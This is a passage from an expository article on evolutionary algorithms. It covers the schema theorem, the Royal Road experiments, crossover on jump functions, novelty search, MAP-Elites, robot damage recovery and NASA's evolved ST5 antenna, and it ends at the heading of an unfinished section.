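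The theorem gives a lower bound on the expected number of copies of a pattern one generation ahead. Exponential growth of short, above-average patterns follows from this only while their advantage lasts, a condition people often omit when they summarize the theorem. A pattern whose strings always scored 20% above average would multiply about sixfold in ten generations if crossover and mutation did no damage. But as the pattern spreads, it raises the population's average, and once every string matches it, its average score equals the population's. The pattern's average score also changes as the strings that match it change.

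The theorem does not show that the algorithm finds optima, or even that it searches well. It holds for any positive fitness function, including one that gives every string a random score, where no method does better than guessing. Altenberg (1995) concluded in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* that the schema theorem has no implications for how well a genetic algorithm performs. People who used it to explain the algorithm's success had tacitly assumed that high-scoring parents tend to have high-scoring children. Whether they do depends on the problem, the encoding and the operators.

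Holland also used the theorem to argue that binary codes are best. White calls this argument informal and reports that critics made a convincing case for using more than two symbols on certain problems.

### The building-block hypothesis

The building-block hypothesis is a separate attempt to explain where better designs come from. White defines a *building block* as a short, low-order schema with above-average fitness. According to the hypothesis, good genetic algorithms work by combining these blocks into better solutions. This makes crossover the main source of progress, although the schema theorem includes only the damage it does.

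Holland's idea of *implicit parallelism* made the hypothesis attractive. A string of L bits matches 2^L schemata, so evaluating one five-bit string gives some information about 32 schemata. Evaluating a population might therefore test many partial solutions at once, and crossover could join the best of them. But one score is weak evidence about any particular schema, and the samples are no longer independent once most of the population is closely related.

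The hypothesis as stated is hard to refute because, according to White, it is vague enough that some interpretations might be true. White separates it from a much stronger version, in which the algorithm converges on the patterns with the best average over all possible strings. Experiments have counted against the stronger version. The emphasis on short patterns is also in doubt, because *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* (2000) derived an equation that includes both the schemata crossover builds and those it breaks, and found no general preference for short, low-order ones.

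### The Royal Road experiments

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland tested the idea by designing a problem to suit it. Their 1992 function scores strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earns 8 points if all its bits are 1 and nothing otherwise. Completed neighbouring blocks earn a bonus of 16 points for a pair, 32 for four in a row and 64 for all eight, so the perfect string scores 256. Crossover should be able to join finished blocks into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on, which is why they called the function a royal road.

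The population had 128 strings, with one-point crossover on 70% of pairs and a mutation rate of 0.005 per bit. The initial results seemed to support the hypothesis. Over 50 runs, the algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the optimum with crossover and 1,022 without. A hill climber, which improves a single string step by step, never found it within 256,000 evaluations.

Then Mitchell and colleagues removed the bonuses for pairs and fours. They expected the search to slow down without these intermediate rewards, but it finished sooner, in 427 generations.

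The next function, R1, was simpler. It has the same eight blocks but no bonuses, so the perfect string scores 64. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared the genetic algorithm with three hill climbers on R1, running each 200 times.

| Method | Average evaluations to the optimum of R1 |
| --- | --- |
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | Never found in 256,000 |
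| Next-ascent hill climbing | Never found in 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |

Random-mutation hill climbing is a very simple search that flips one random bit and keeps the result unless the score falls. It was ten times faster than the genetic algorithm on a problem meant to favour crossover.

Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the random-mutation climber outperforms the others because it accepts ties. A block with seven 1s scores no more than a block with none, so a climber that insists on improvement usually can't find a flip to accept. The random-mutation climber keeps drifting until all eight bits happen to be 1. A single block on its own takes about 301 evaluations. With eight blocks, many flips land in blocks that are already complete, and the climber rejects them, so the last block takes about 8 × 301, or 2,400 evaluations. Adding the waits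 for all eight gives 301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), about 6,550, which is close to the measured figure.

The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of *hitchhiking*. Among 128 random strings, about four blocks are complete at the start. Suppose a string has a complete third block, but its fourth block is 01101101. Selection copies whole strings, so as the third block spreads, the zeros in the fourth spread with it. The population then holds many copies of one bad fourth block instead of 128 independent attempts. Crossover can't help, because it swaps the same bad block between related strings. Blocks next to the successful one suffer most, since one-point crossover rarely separates neighbours.

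The bonuses in the 1992 function made this worse. A string with a completed pair scored 32, compared with 8 for a string with one block, so its descendants took over the population within a few generations. Mitchell and colleagues tracked the patterns during runs and saw other finished blocks become rare or disappear as a pair spread, so the algorithm had to find them again.

To estimate what crossover could achieve without this problem, they analysed an idealized algorithm that draws completely random strings and immediately copies any finished block into a saved string. It needs about 700 evaluations for R1, roughly a ninth of the hill climber's total. The algorithm can't be used in practice because it must be given the blocks in advance, but its result is a target for real algorithms. A real algorithm would have to select slowly enough to keep its samples independent but strongly enough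 not to lose good blocks, and these requirements conflict.

Hitchhiking is probably only part of the explanation. In *The Royal Road Not Taken*, Howard and Sheppard (2004) built a model of the search on R1 that treats the bits of every unfinished block as freshly random in each generation, so that no bad bits can spread. It still needed about 18,400 evaluations, compared with 64,500 for their real genetic algorithm and 6,200 for the hill climber. Larger populations reduced hitchhiking and other accidents of sampling, but every extra member required another evaluation per generation. The best compromise was a population of about 500, which took 33,000 evaluations. They attributed the genetic algorithm's slowness mainly to the evaluations needed to maintain a population. Their model may even overstate the harm done by hitchhiking, because it refreshes the bits more thoroughly than any real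 mutation could.

The results undermine the belief that problems made of building blocks automatically favour genetic algorithms. Crossover still helped on the 1992 function, where it nearly halved the number of generations. R1 has no points where a climber that accepts ties can get stuck. In preliminary runs on R4, a 128-bit function with gentler rewards for combining blocks, the genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the random-mutation climber. Neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations.

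### Where crossover provably helps

A *jump function* does contain a trap. Let |x| be the number of 1s in a string x of n bits, and let k be the width of the gap. Then

Jump(x) = |x| + k if |x| ≤ n − k or |x| = n, and n − |x| otherwise.

With n = 100 and k = 3, the score climbs to 100 at 97 ones, drops to 2 at 98 and 1 at 99, then reaches its maximum of 103 at 100 ones. Every string with exactly three zeros is a local optimum. To improve on one, a (1+1) algorithm must flip all three zeros at once, which takes about 2.7 million evaluations on average.

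Crossover can produce the all-ones string from two parents that each have three zeros, all in different places. At each of those six positions, one parent has a 1 and the other has a 0. Uniform crossover picks the 1 every time with probability (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64, and mutation then leaves the child unchanged about 37% of the time, so about one try in 175 succeeds. If the parents share a zero, crossover cannot fix it, and mutation has to. Two random local optima share no zeros 91% of the time, but the members of a real population are usually closely related, which makes shared zeros more likely.

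Jansen and Wegener's *On the Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* used this function to give the first proof that crossover can make an evolutionary algorithm substantially faster. Mutation alone needs on the order of n^k evaluations, while their algorithm with crossover needs at most about 4^k times a polynomial in n. The proof required crossover to be extremely rare, on the order of one step in kn, or one in 300 for this example, so that mutation has time to spread the population over different local optima before crossover is needed.

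Theorists have spent more than two decades trying to remove that condition. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* reviews their results and adds a new one. The table shows how the bounds grow but leaves out all constants and some logarithms, so its last column gives only relative sizes. The algorithms with crossover may do better than their proved bounds.

| Algorithm | Order of the bound | For n = 100, k = 5 |
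| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutation only | n^k | 10 billion |
| Crossover at an ordinary rate | n^(k−1) | 100 million |
| Crossover between the most distant parents | k·4^k·n·log n | 3.4 million |
| Crossover with strong measures to keep diversity | 4^k + n·log n | 1,700 |

The third row is the new result. The algorithm often picks the two members of the population that differ in the most positions, and crosses them. The proof shows that mutation and crossover build up diversity together, although theorists had generally assumed that crossover reduces it or leaves it unchanged. Mutation occasionally increases the largest distance between any two strings in the population. Crossover then creates more pairs at that distance, so losing one string no longer undoes the gain. Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2025), in *Achieving Tight Runtime Bounds on Jumpk*, also proved that genetic algorithms can evolve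 nearly maximal diversity on this problem. They note that a bound like Jansen and Wegener's remains unproved for the standard algorithm with a realistic crossover rate.

Crossover can also help without a diverse population. The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm makes λ heavily mutated children from a single parent and keeps the best, which usually scores worse than the parent. It then crosses that child with the parent λ times, taking most bits from the parent, to try to keep the useful changes and undo the harmful ones. With good settings and a fixed k, its running time on jump functions grows no faster than about n^((k+1)/2), or n³ for k = 5. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (2026) studies the part of the run in which the algorithm leaves a local optimum.

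### When recombination pays

Researchers now broadly agree that crossover helps when the population contains good designs that differ from one another, and when parts of those designs still work once combined. It helps most where mutation would have to make several changes at once. One example is finding the shortest routes between all pairs of towns, because a good route from A to B and a good route from B to C join into a route from A to C. Theorists have proved that crossover helps on that problem and on versions of graph colouring. On smooth problems such as OneMax the gains are smaller, and maintaining a population may take more computation than crossover saves.

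Prügel-Bennett's *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing* (2004) studied a case between these extremes, a steady slope interrupted by hurdles. The genetic algorithm beat two hill-climbing algorithms even without crossover, and did substantially better with it.

In one respect, jump functions make crossover look easier to use than it is. The successful crossover produces the optimum and ends the run, so its effect on the population doesn't matter. Most practical searches need crossover to help many times, and each success makes the next one harder by reducing diversity. Lengler and Offermann point out that when a child of uniform crossover replaces one parent, its expected distance from the other is half the distance between the parents. They also argue, without proof, that spreading one new gene through a larger population removes about half its diversity.

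Their remedy is to keep only the useful part of a successful cross. Suppose a child y scores better than its parent x. The algorithm then makes about λ more children, taking each bit from y with probability 1/λ and otherwise from x. Often one of these children differs from x by little more than the change that improved the score, so it can replace x while preserving most of the population's diversity. They tested this on LeadingOnes, which scores a string by the number of 1s before its first 0 and so requires a long series of separate improvements. For a string of n bits, standard genetic algorithms need on the order of n² evaluations, while theirs, with a population of two, needs at most about n^(5/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. In simulations it was also competitive on several other problems, though not the best on all of them.

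## Why the search gets stuck, and what searching for variety does

Crossover needs parents that differ, but selection keeps removing differences. On OneMax this does little harm, because every improvement leads towards the same string. On other problems the whole population can end up at a design that is better than its neighbours but not the best possible.

### Local optima, convergence and deception

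The number 15 in Goldberg's binary code was a local optimum of this kind, and so was any string with exactly three zeros under the jump function. Such optima are hard to leave after *premature convergence*, when the population has become near-copies of one design before the search has found a good one. The search then explores only designs close to that one. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes this problem in earlier experiments with simulated robots made of soft materials. The runs together produced many different bodies, but most of the bodies within any one run were alike.

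A problem is *deceptive* if following higher scores leads away from the solution. For example, suppose the five-bit string 11111 scores 5, and every other five-bit string scores 4 minus its number of 1s.

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strings of this kind | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

From almost any starting string, the random-mutation hill climber of the Royal Road experiments changes its 1s to 0s one at a time until it reaches 00000, and stays there. It finds 11111 only if it starts there, or if it starts with four 1s and flips the remaining 0 first. From a random start, the chance of this is 1 in 16. With 20 bits and the same scoring rule (20 for all 1s, otherwise 19 minus the number of 1s), the chance is about 1 in 500,000.

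Crossover doesn't help here, because the short patterns with higher average scores also lead away from the best string. Strings that begin with 0 score 2 on average, while those that begin with 1 score about 1.4. The pattern `000**` averages 3, and `111**` only 1.5. A population that copies and combines the higher-scoring patterns will therefore assemble 00000. Unlike Needle, which gave selection no information, this function gives it misleading information, so blind guessing, which takes 32 tries on average, is more reliable than climbing.

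Goldberg's original 1987 definition of deception concerned patterns like these. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses the word more loosely, for any problem on which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Its example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together. A score based on the distance between the fingers would reward pulling, which keeps them trapped.

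Engineers have several standard remedies for a search that gets stuck. Some algorithms make similar designs share their score, so designs crowded around one peak each score lower. Others let designs compete only with designs of a similar age. A third remedy is to train the system on a series of easier tasks before the real one. Lehman and Stanley object that the first two still follow the score in the end, so they will fail if the score is misleading enough. The third requires someone to know the intermediate steps in advance, which is difficult for an ambitious goal.

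### Crossing low ground in Avida

A lineage can sometimes pass through bad designs on the way to a good one. The best-documented case is an experiment that Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used Avida, the digital world of self-copying programs, where a program ran faster if it performed any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The simplest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32.

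EQU outputs a 1 wherever two inputs match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic operation among Avida's 26 instructions was "not and", and EQU needs at least five "not and" operations. The shortest EQU program the team could write by hand took 19 instructions.

Each population started as 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions, and ran for about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's pace. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU in another 50, and none evolved it, even though they tried more genotypes (21.5 million on average, against 12.2 million). Rewards for simpler functions had given the first 50 populations the partial credit that Needle lacks. No particular simpler function was essential, though. When the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two of them at a time, in all 36 possible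 ways, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

Because Avida records every birth, the team could trace one winning lineage back to its ancestor, mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two cut it by more than half. The mutation right after the first of these two repaired the damage. The second, at step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform one of the simplest functions, and the next mutation produced EQU.

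That could have been a coincidence, so the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that performed EQU, and the program could no longer perform it. The step just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 successful populations, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation.

The (1+1) algorithm would have rejected that step. In Avida a weak program still copies itself, only more slowly, until a neighbour's offspring happens to overwrite it. Only two individuals ever carried the genotype of step 110, so the lineage could easily have died out there. The tracing also covers only successful lineages, so it doesn't show how many harmful mutations led to nothing useful. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they made the problem too easy by choosing a function that can be built from simpler useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires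 such simpler functions. An engineer still has to supply the useful intermediate steps or find a search that doesn't need them.

### Tests that evolve against the designs

One such search changes the tests while the designs evolve. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, applied this to sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which looks at two positions and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. Comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again sorts any three numbers. For example, it turns 3 2 1 into 2 3 1, then 2 1 3, then 1 2 3. The aim is to use as few comparisons as possible. For 16 numbers, the best human design used 65 comparisons in 1962. People later reduced this to 63, which many thought was the limit, then to 62, and in 1969 to 60.

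Hillis evolved 65,536 sorting networks at a time on a parallel computer and scored each by the share of test inputs it sorted correctly. He started them all with the 32 comparisons that begin most of the best known networks. Early in a run, one solution or a few equally good ones usually spread through the population, and progress stopped. The best network evolved this way had 65 comparisons. Much of the computing was also wasted, because after a few generations nearly every network passed nearly every test.

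So he added a second population, made of tests. Each of these "parasites" was a set of 10 to 20 inputs, and its score was the number that the network at the same location failed to sort. When a flawed network becomes common, inputs that expose its flaw score well and multiply. This lowers the network's own score and gives rarer networks a better chance to reproduce, so a local optimum stops being one after the population converges on it.

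Runs with a fixed score tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with evolving tests were still changing after tens of thousands. The best network from the runs with evolving tests used 61 comparisons, one more than the best human design. That is a single result, on a problem where the program started with half the answer, but Hillis reports that runs with evolving tests were consistently better and faster.

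Evolving the tests creates new ways for the search to fail. If the tests become so hard that every network fails all of them, the networks all score the same and selection can't favor any of them. Researchers call this disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes using milder parasites to prevent it, and its results suggest that this helps on sorting networks. Lehman and Stanley mention another failure, in which the two sides cycle through the same strategies without improving. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses an approach related to Hillis's to evolve questions for training a language model, and looks for ones that are challenging but solvable.

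### Novelty without a goal

A more radical answer came from Picbreeder, a website for breeding images. Visitors pick the pictures they like, and the program recombines and mutates them to make the next set. According to Lehman and colleagues, Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, was breeding from an image that resembled an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels. In a short time he had bred a recognisable car. Someone choosing pictures for their likeness to a car would hardly have started from an alien's face. Stanley concluded that a search might do better without an objective, and he and Joel Lehman developed the idea into *novelty search*.

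The procedure replaces the fitness score with a measure of how unusual a design's behaviour is:

1. Choose a description of behaviour and a distance between descriptions. For a robot in a maze, the description might be the place where it ends up.
2. Give each design x a novelty score ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where μ₁ to μₖ are the k designs that behave most like x. These neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier designs.
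3. If the novelty of a new design is above a threshold, add it to the archive.
4. Breed from the designs with the highest novelty, and repeat from step 2.

If k = 2 and earlier robots stopped 10, 12 and 13 metres down a corridor, a new robot that stops at 11 metres has a novelty of 1. One that stops at 30 metres has a novelty of 17.5, because its two nearest neighbours are 17 and 18 metres away. The goal's location doesn't affect these scores. The program uses the goal only as a stopping condition. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already visited and left.

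Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots steered through mazes by small neural networks. They compared it with a sensible fitness function, the robot's closeness to the goal when its time ran out. Both versions used the same evolutionary algorithm with the same settings, and a third version chose parents at random. Each run had up to 250,000 evaluations. The medium maze has some dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, a robot has to pass through places much farther from the goal before it can reach it.

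| Parents chosen by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

A later passage of the paper reports four successes on the hard maze for selection by closeness. On that maze, selecting by closeness worked no better than ignoring it. Even on the medium maze, novelty search needed only a third as many evaluations as selection by closeness, about 18,000 against 56,000.

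One objection to novelty search is that there are far more ways to be different than to be useful. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that a robot could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because stopping a little farther out counted as new every time but did not help the robots get round walls. Selecting for closeness to the goal solved it in only 2 of 100, so the result doesn't favor that method, but it does show how much novelty search had depended on the outer walls.

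The size of the behaviour space alone doesn't seem to cause this weakness, though Mouret and Clune attribute it to very large behaviour spaces in general. When Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times during a run, describing its behaviour with 400 numbers, novelty search solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as before. They think this is because their algorithm starts with very small networks, which can produce only simple behaviours, and enlarges them gradually.

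The content of the description matters more. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in different parts of the maze could count as the same, the success rate fell to 11 in 40. Describing a robot by its final position works well partly because the task is to reach a position. Whoever picks the description therefore supplies some of the guidance that the fitness function used to give.

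### MAP-Elites: the best of each kind

Novelty search alone has no preference for a fast robot over a slow one that ends up in the same place. *Quality diversity* puts the preference back, but only among designs of the same kind. Lehman and Stanley had pointed out that it makes little sense to have butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers on speed. MAP-Elites, the best-known algorithm of this type, handles the problem with a grid:

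1. Choose a fitness function and a few dimensions in which designs should vary, such as a robot's height and weight. Divide each dimension into intervals, so that together they form a grid of cells.
2. Generate some random designs, measure them, and put each in the cell it belongs to. If two belong in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its design, by mutation, crossover or both.
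4. Measure the child's fitness and its position on every dimension. It may belong in a different cell from its parent.
5. Put the child in its cell if that cell is empty or the occupant scores lower. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat from step 3.

The designs in the grid make up the population. A new design competes only with the one already in its cell, so a poor design of a rare kind stays in the grid until the search finds a better one of that kind.

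For the 20-bit version of the deceptive function, this method can use one cell for each possible number of 1s, from 0 to 20. The search starts from the string of all 0s, and each child is a copy of its parent with one random bit flipped. A string with nineteen 1s has the lowest possible score, 0, but it is kept because it competes only with other strings that have nineteen 1s. Flipping its one remaining 0 then produces the best string. The search gets there in about 1,100 evaluations on average, compared with about a million for blind guessing.

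The dimension suits this problem unusually well. If the cells recorded only the first two bits, there would be four cells, each would end up holding strings with 0s in the remaining positions, and the search would be as stuck as before.

Mouret and Clune found a similar effect in a less artificial problem. They evolved small neural networks to decide whether a pattern appears on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The grid's dimensions were a network's connection cost and how far it divides into modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than a standard evolutionary algorithm and also produced better individual networks, even though the standard algorithm selected only for performance. Most networks had a parent from a nearby cell, but the full ancestry of four networks picked at random passed through many regions of the grid. The paper was a preliminary draft, and the problem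 was already known to be deceptive, which favours a method that preserves variety.

### A map of 13,000 gaits

A grid full of different designs is also useful after the search is over. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used one to help a six-legged robot cope with injuries nobody had planned for. Fitness was walking speed, and the grid's six dimensions were the share of time each foot spent on the ground. With five levels per foot, the grid had 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. MAP-Elites ran 40 million evaluations on a simulation of the undamaged robot, which took about two weeks on one computer, and found a gait for each of roughly 13,000 cells.

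The physical robot then carries this map. When its speed drops, it tries the gait that the map rates highest, measures the result, and corrects its predictions for that gait and for similar ones. After a single test, leaving out measurement noise, the corrected prediction for a gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, y) · (m − P(y)),

where P is the speed on the map, y is the gait just tested, m is its measured speed, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 for the same gait to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the map gave the tested gait 0.32 metres per second and the injured robot managed 0.10. A gait with similarity 0.5 and a mapped speed of 0.30 drops to 0.19, while a very different gait keeps its rating and may be the next to try. The choice of the next test also favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain. The robot stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed it still predicts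 for any gait.

These are the median speeds in metres per second, next to those of a standard gait designed by hand:

| Condition | Standard gait | After adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The standard gait assumes six working legs, so its performance in the damaged cases shows how bad the injury was, and beating it is not very impressive. The speed of the recovery is more impressive. Across the four kinds of damage, the robot found a working gait in a median of 66 seconds and eight trials, and 95% of the runs finished within 134 seconds. Without the map, the same kind of trial-and-error learning, applied directly to the 36 numbers that define a gait, did not find a working one.

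One cell of the grid was for robots that walked without their feet touching the ground. The researchers assumed it would stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it. Lehman and colleagues report that when the team watched the video, they saw that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows. The simulation did not count the first few tenths of a second, so the feet could touch the ground while the robot turned over. An ordinary search for the fastest gait would probably have discarded this one early on, but MAP-Elites keeps the best gait it finds for each cell.

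Lehman and colleagues also describe a similar surprise that Ecarlat and colleagues had with a robot arm. Ecarlat's team used MAP-Elites to collect ways of moving a small box to as many places as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box around. Instead, the search found a way to force the gripper open with the box. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, then swept the gripper quickly across the table and into the box, which forced the fingers apart and wedged the box between them. The arm could then carry the box almost as if the gripper still worked.

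### Choosing the dimensions

MAP-Elites and related methods are now used well beyond robotics. *Quality Diversity for Reliable Data Driven Time-Use Optimization* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to planning how people spend their time. *DEI* (2026) uses a grid to collect programs that compete for control of a simulated computer's memory. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) studies varied sets of designs that evolve against varied opponents, combining Hillis's ideas with those of MAP-Elites. Systems in which a language model writes the variations often keep similar archives.

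In most of this work a person still picks the dimensions. How much the choice matters depends on the problem. It determined the result for the deceptive function, but Cully and colleagues got much the same recovery in simulation when they drew six dimensions at random from a list of 63. For robots that handle objects, *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) says the main difficulty is finding a test of success, a score and a description of behaviour that work together. It samples many combinations instead of relying on an expert to find a good one. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (2025) has the program learn the dimensions from the robot's sensor data, and reports that this solves deceptive problems efficiently without expert knowledge of the task.

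Learned dimensions are hard to divide into a grid because nobody knows their limits beforehand. Grids also become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maze robot described by 30 positions along its path, which makes 60 dimensions. Even with each dimension split into only two intervals, the grid would have about 10^18 cells, most of them impossible to fill.

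Their solution treats quality diversity as an ordinary genetic algorithm with one extra step, which adjusts the scores before selection. MAP-Elites in effect keeps the best score in each cell of its grid and lowers every other score to minus infinity. Seen this way, the grid is optional. Their own adjustment favours a design if it outperforms its neighbours or behaves differently from the designs that outperform it. It did significantly better than the existing methods on standard benchmarks.

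Some newer methods of damage recovery don't rely on bigger maps. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) uses no map. It evolves a new gait after the injury and gets the robot walking again in under an hour, which is far slower than 66 seconds but avoids the two weeks of simulation. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) keeps a set of ready-made gaits, but estimates how each is likely to behave when the robot repeats it and updates those estimates during recovery.

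Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, used a real four-legged robot instead of a simulated one. It built its repertoire from five hours of walking, and the program learned the repertoire's dimensions for itself. They replaced mutation with reinforcement learning, in which a network adjusts itself to earn more reward, because evolutionary methods usually need too many trials for a physical robot. People still defined the reward and the set of safe postures. The repertoire gave the best recovery in three of five kinds of real damage, with two runs of each method. When whole legs failed in simulation, it did worse than a method that had learned only eight gaits, all required to be nearly as fast as the best.

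## Useful designs that engineers would not have drawn

The gaits in the last section only had to work in a laboratory, but the antenna evolved for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission had to survive a launch and then carry a satellite's radio link. The NASA papers record what the engineers asked for and how they scored the candidates, so we can see where the antenna's odd shape came from.

### An antenna for three small satellites

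NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, to test new technology and measure the effects of solar activity on Earth's magnetic surroundings. The original plan was for them to orbit about 35,000 km up and communicate with a 34-metre ground dish. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) list the antenna's main requirements in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*.

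| Property | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Frequencies | 8,470 MHz to transmit, 7,209.125 MHz to receive |
| Standing wave ratio | Below 1.2 to transmit, below 1.5 to receive |
| Gain | At least 0 dBic at every angle from 40° to 80° off the axis, all the way round |
| Size | Less than 15.24 cm in height and in diameter |
| Mass | Less than 165 g |

*Gain* is the strength of the signal in a given direction. A gain of 0 dBic matches an ideal antenna that spreads the same power evenly in all directions, and every 3 dB doubles the strength. The "c" stands for circular polarization, in which the wave's electric field rotates as it travels. The *standing wave ratio* measures how much power is reflected from the antenna back to the transmitter. A ratio of 1 means no reflection, 1.2 means just under 1%, and 1.5 means 4%. The hard part was covering such a wide band of angles with a circularly polarized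 wave at two well-separated frequencies.

NASA gave the contract to the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University. Its engineers used conventional methods to design a quadrifilar helix, a known type of antenna with four wires wound around a common axis. Lohn's group worked on the same problem independently.

### Two encodings and two scores

The group first used their experience with wire antennas to narrow the search to designs with four identical arms, each a quarter turn from the next. The genotype therefore described only one arm, and the program made three rotated copies of it. The group then wrote two genetic algorithms.

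One algorithm evolved a growth program, a tree of drawing commands. "Forward" adds a straight wire of a given length and thickness, and three "rotate" commands turn the drawing direction about the x, y or z axis. Wherever the tree branches, the arm branches too. The other algorithm allowed no branches, and its genotype listed the three real-valued coordinates of each point where the wire bends or ends, so an arm with four segments needed 12 numbers.

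| | Growth program | Real numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 200 | 50, with half kept each generation |
| Mutation rate | 50% | 1%, with a typical change of 10% of the allowed range |
| Target gain in the score | 0.5 dBic | 3 dBic |
| Standing wave ratio in the score | Yes | No |

The runs with real numbers stopped after 100 generations, or sooner if the best score had not improved for 40 generations or the average score had not improved for 10.

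The growth programs had to minimize a product of three terms, F = V × G × O.

- V is the product of two adjusted standing wave ratios. At the transmit frequency, a ratio v counts as v + 2(v − 1.15) if it is above 1.15, as itself between 1.1 and 1.15, and as 1.1 below that. The receive frequency has the same rule with 1.25 in place of 1.15.
- G = 1 + 0.1 × (the sum of all shortfalls below 0.5 dBic). The program samples the gain every 5°, from 40° to 90° off the axis and all the way round.
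- O = 1 + 0.1 × (the number of samples with a gain below 0.01 dBic).

The best possible score is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1, or 1.21, because a ratio better than 1.1 doesn't improve it. If the gain in a single sampled direction drops to −1 dBic, G becomes 1.15 and O becomes 1.1, which worsens the score to 1.53. The target of 0.5 dBic was half a decibel above the requirement to leave room for errors in the simulation.

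The real-number algorithm used a simpler sum, again to be minimized:

F = Σ (3 − g)², over every direction from 40° to 80° and both frequencies where the gain g is below 3 dBic.

A gain of 2 adds 1 to this score, and a gain of 0 adds 9.

Both algorithms tested their designs in a standard simulator, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, version 4. The satellite is 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, so a full simulation is slow. During the search, the simulator instead treated the satellite's top as an infinite metal sheet, and the group later checked good designs on a sheet of the real size. To allow for small manufacturing errors, the program scored each branching design several times, with slightly different joint angles and wire thicknesses, and kept the worst score. Antennas that evolved under this rule also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

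### How it compared with the contractor's antenna

The group built the best antenna from each algorithm. The branching antenna, ST5-3-10, met the gain requirement in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Its measured standing wave ratios were slightly too high, which Lohn and colleagues attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment.

The contractor's helix did not strictly meet the gain requirement, partly by choice. The mission had also issued a "desired" specification that asked for more gain near 90°, and its managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to that, so the contractor's engineers designed for it. The evolved antenna was therefore better on the written requirement, but the helix was better on the desired specification. Lohn, Hornby and Linden called the two "comparable in performance" when they entered the work for a prize in 2004. Hornby, Lohn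 and Linden (2011) went further in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, writing that both evolved antennas outperformed the helix.

The evolved antenna needed neither a matching network, which adapts an antenna to its transmitter, nor a phasing circuit, which feeds its wires in the right sequence. The group estimated that designing and building the first prototype took three person-months, compared with five for the helix. However, ST5-3-10 was somewhat hard to make without automated machines for bending and soldering wire.

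These results do not show that evolution was the best way to search. The group wanted a working antenna, so they did not compare their algorithms with each other or with other search methods, and did not repeat runs to collect statistics.

### A new orbit, and a new antenna within a month

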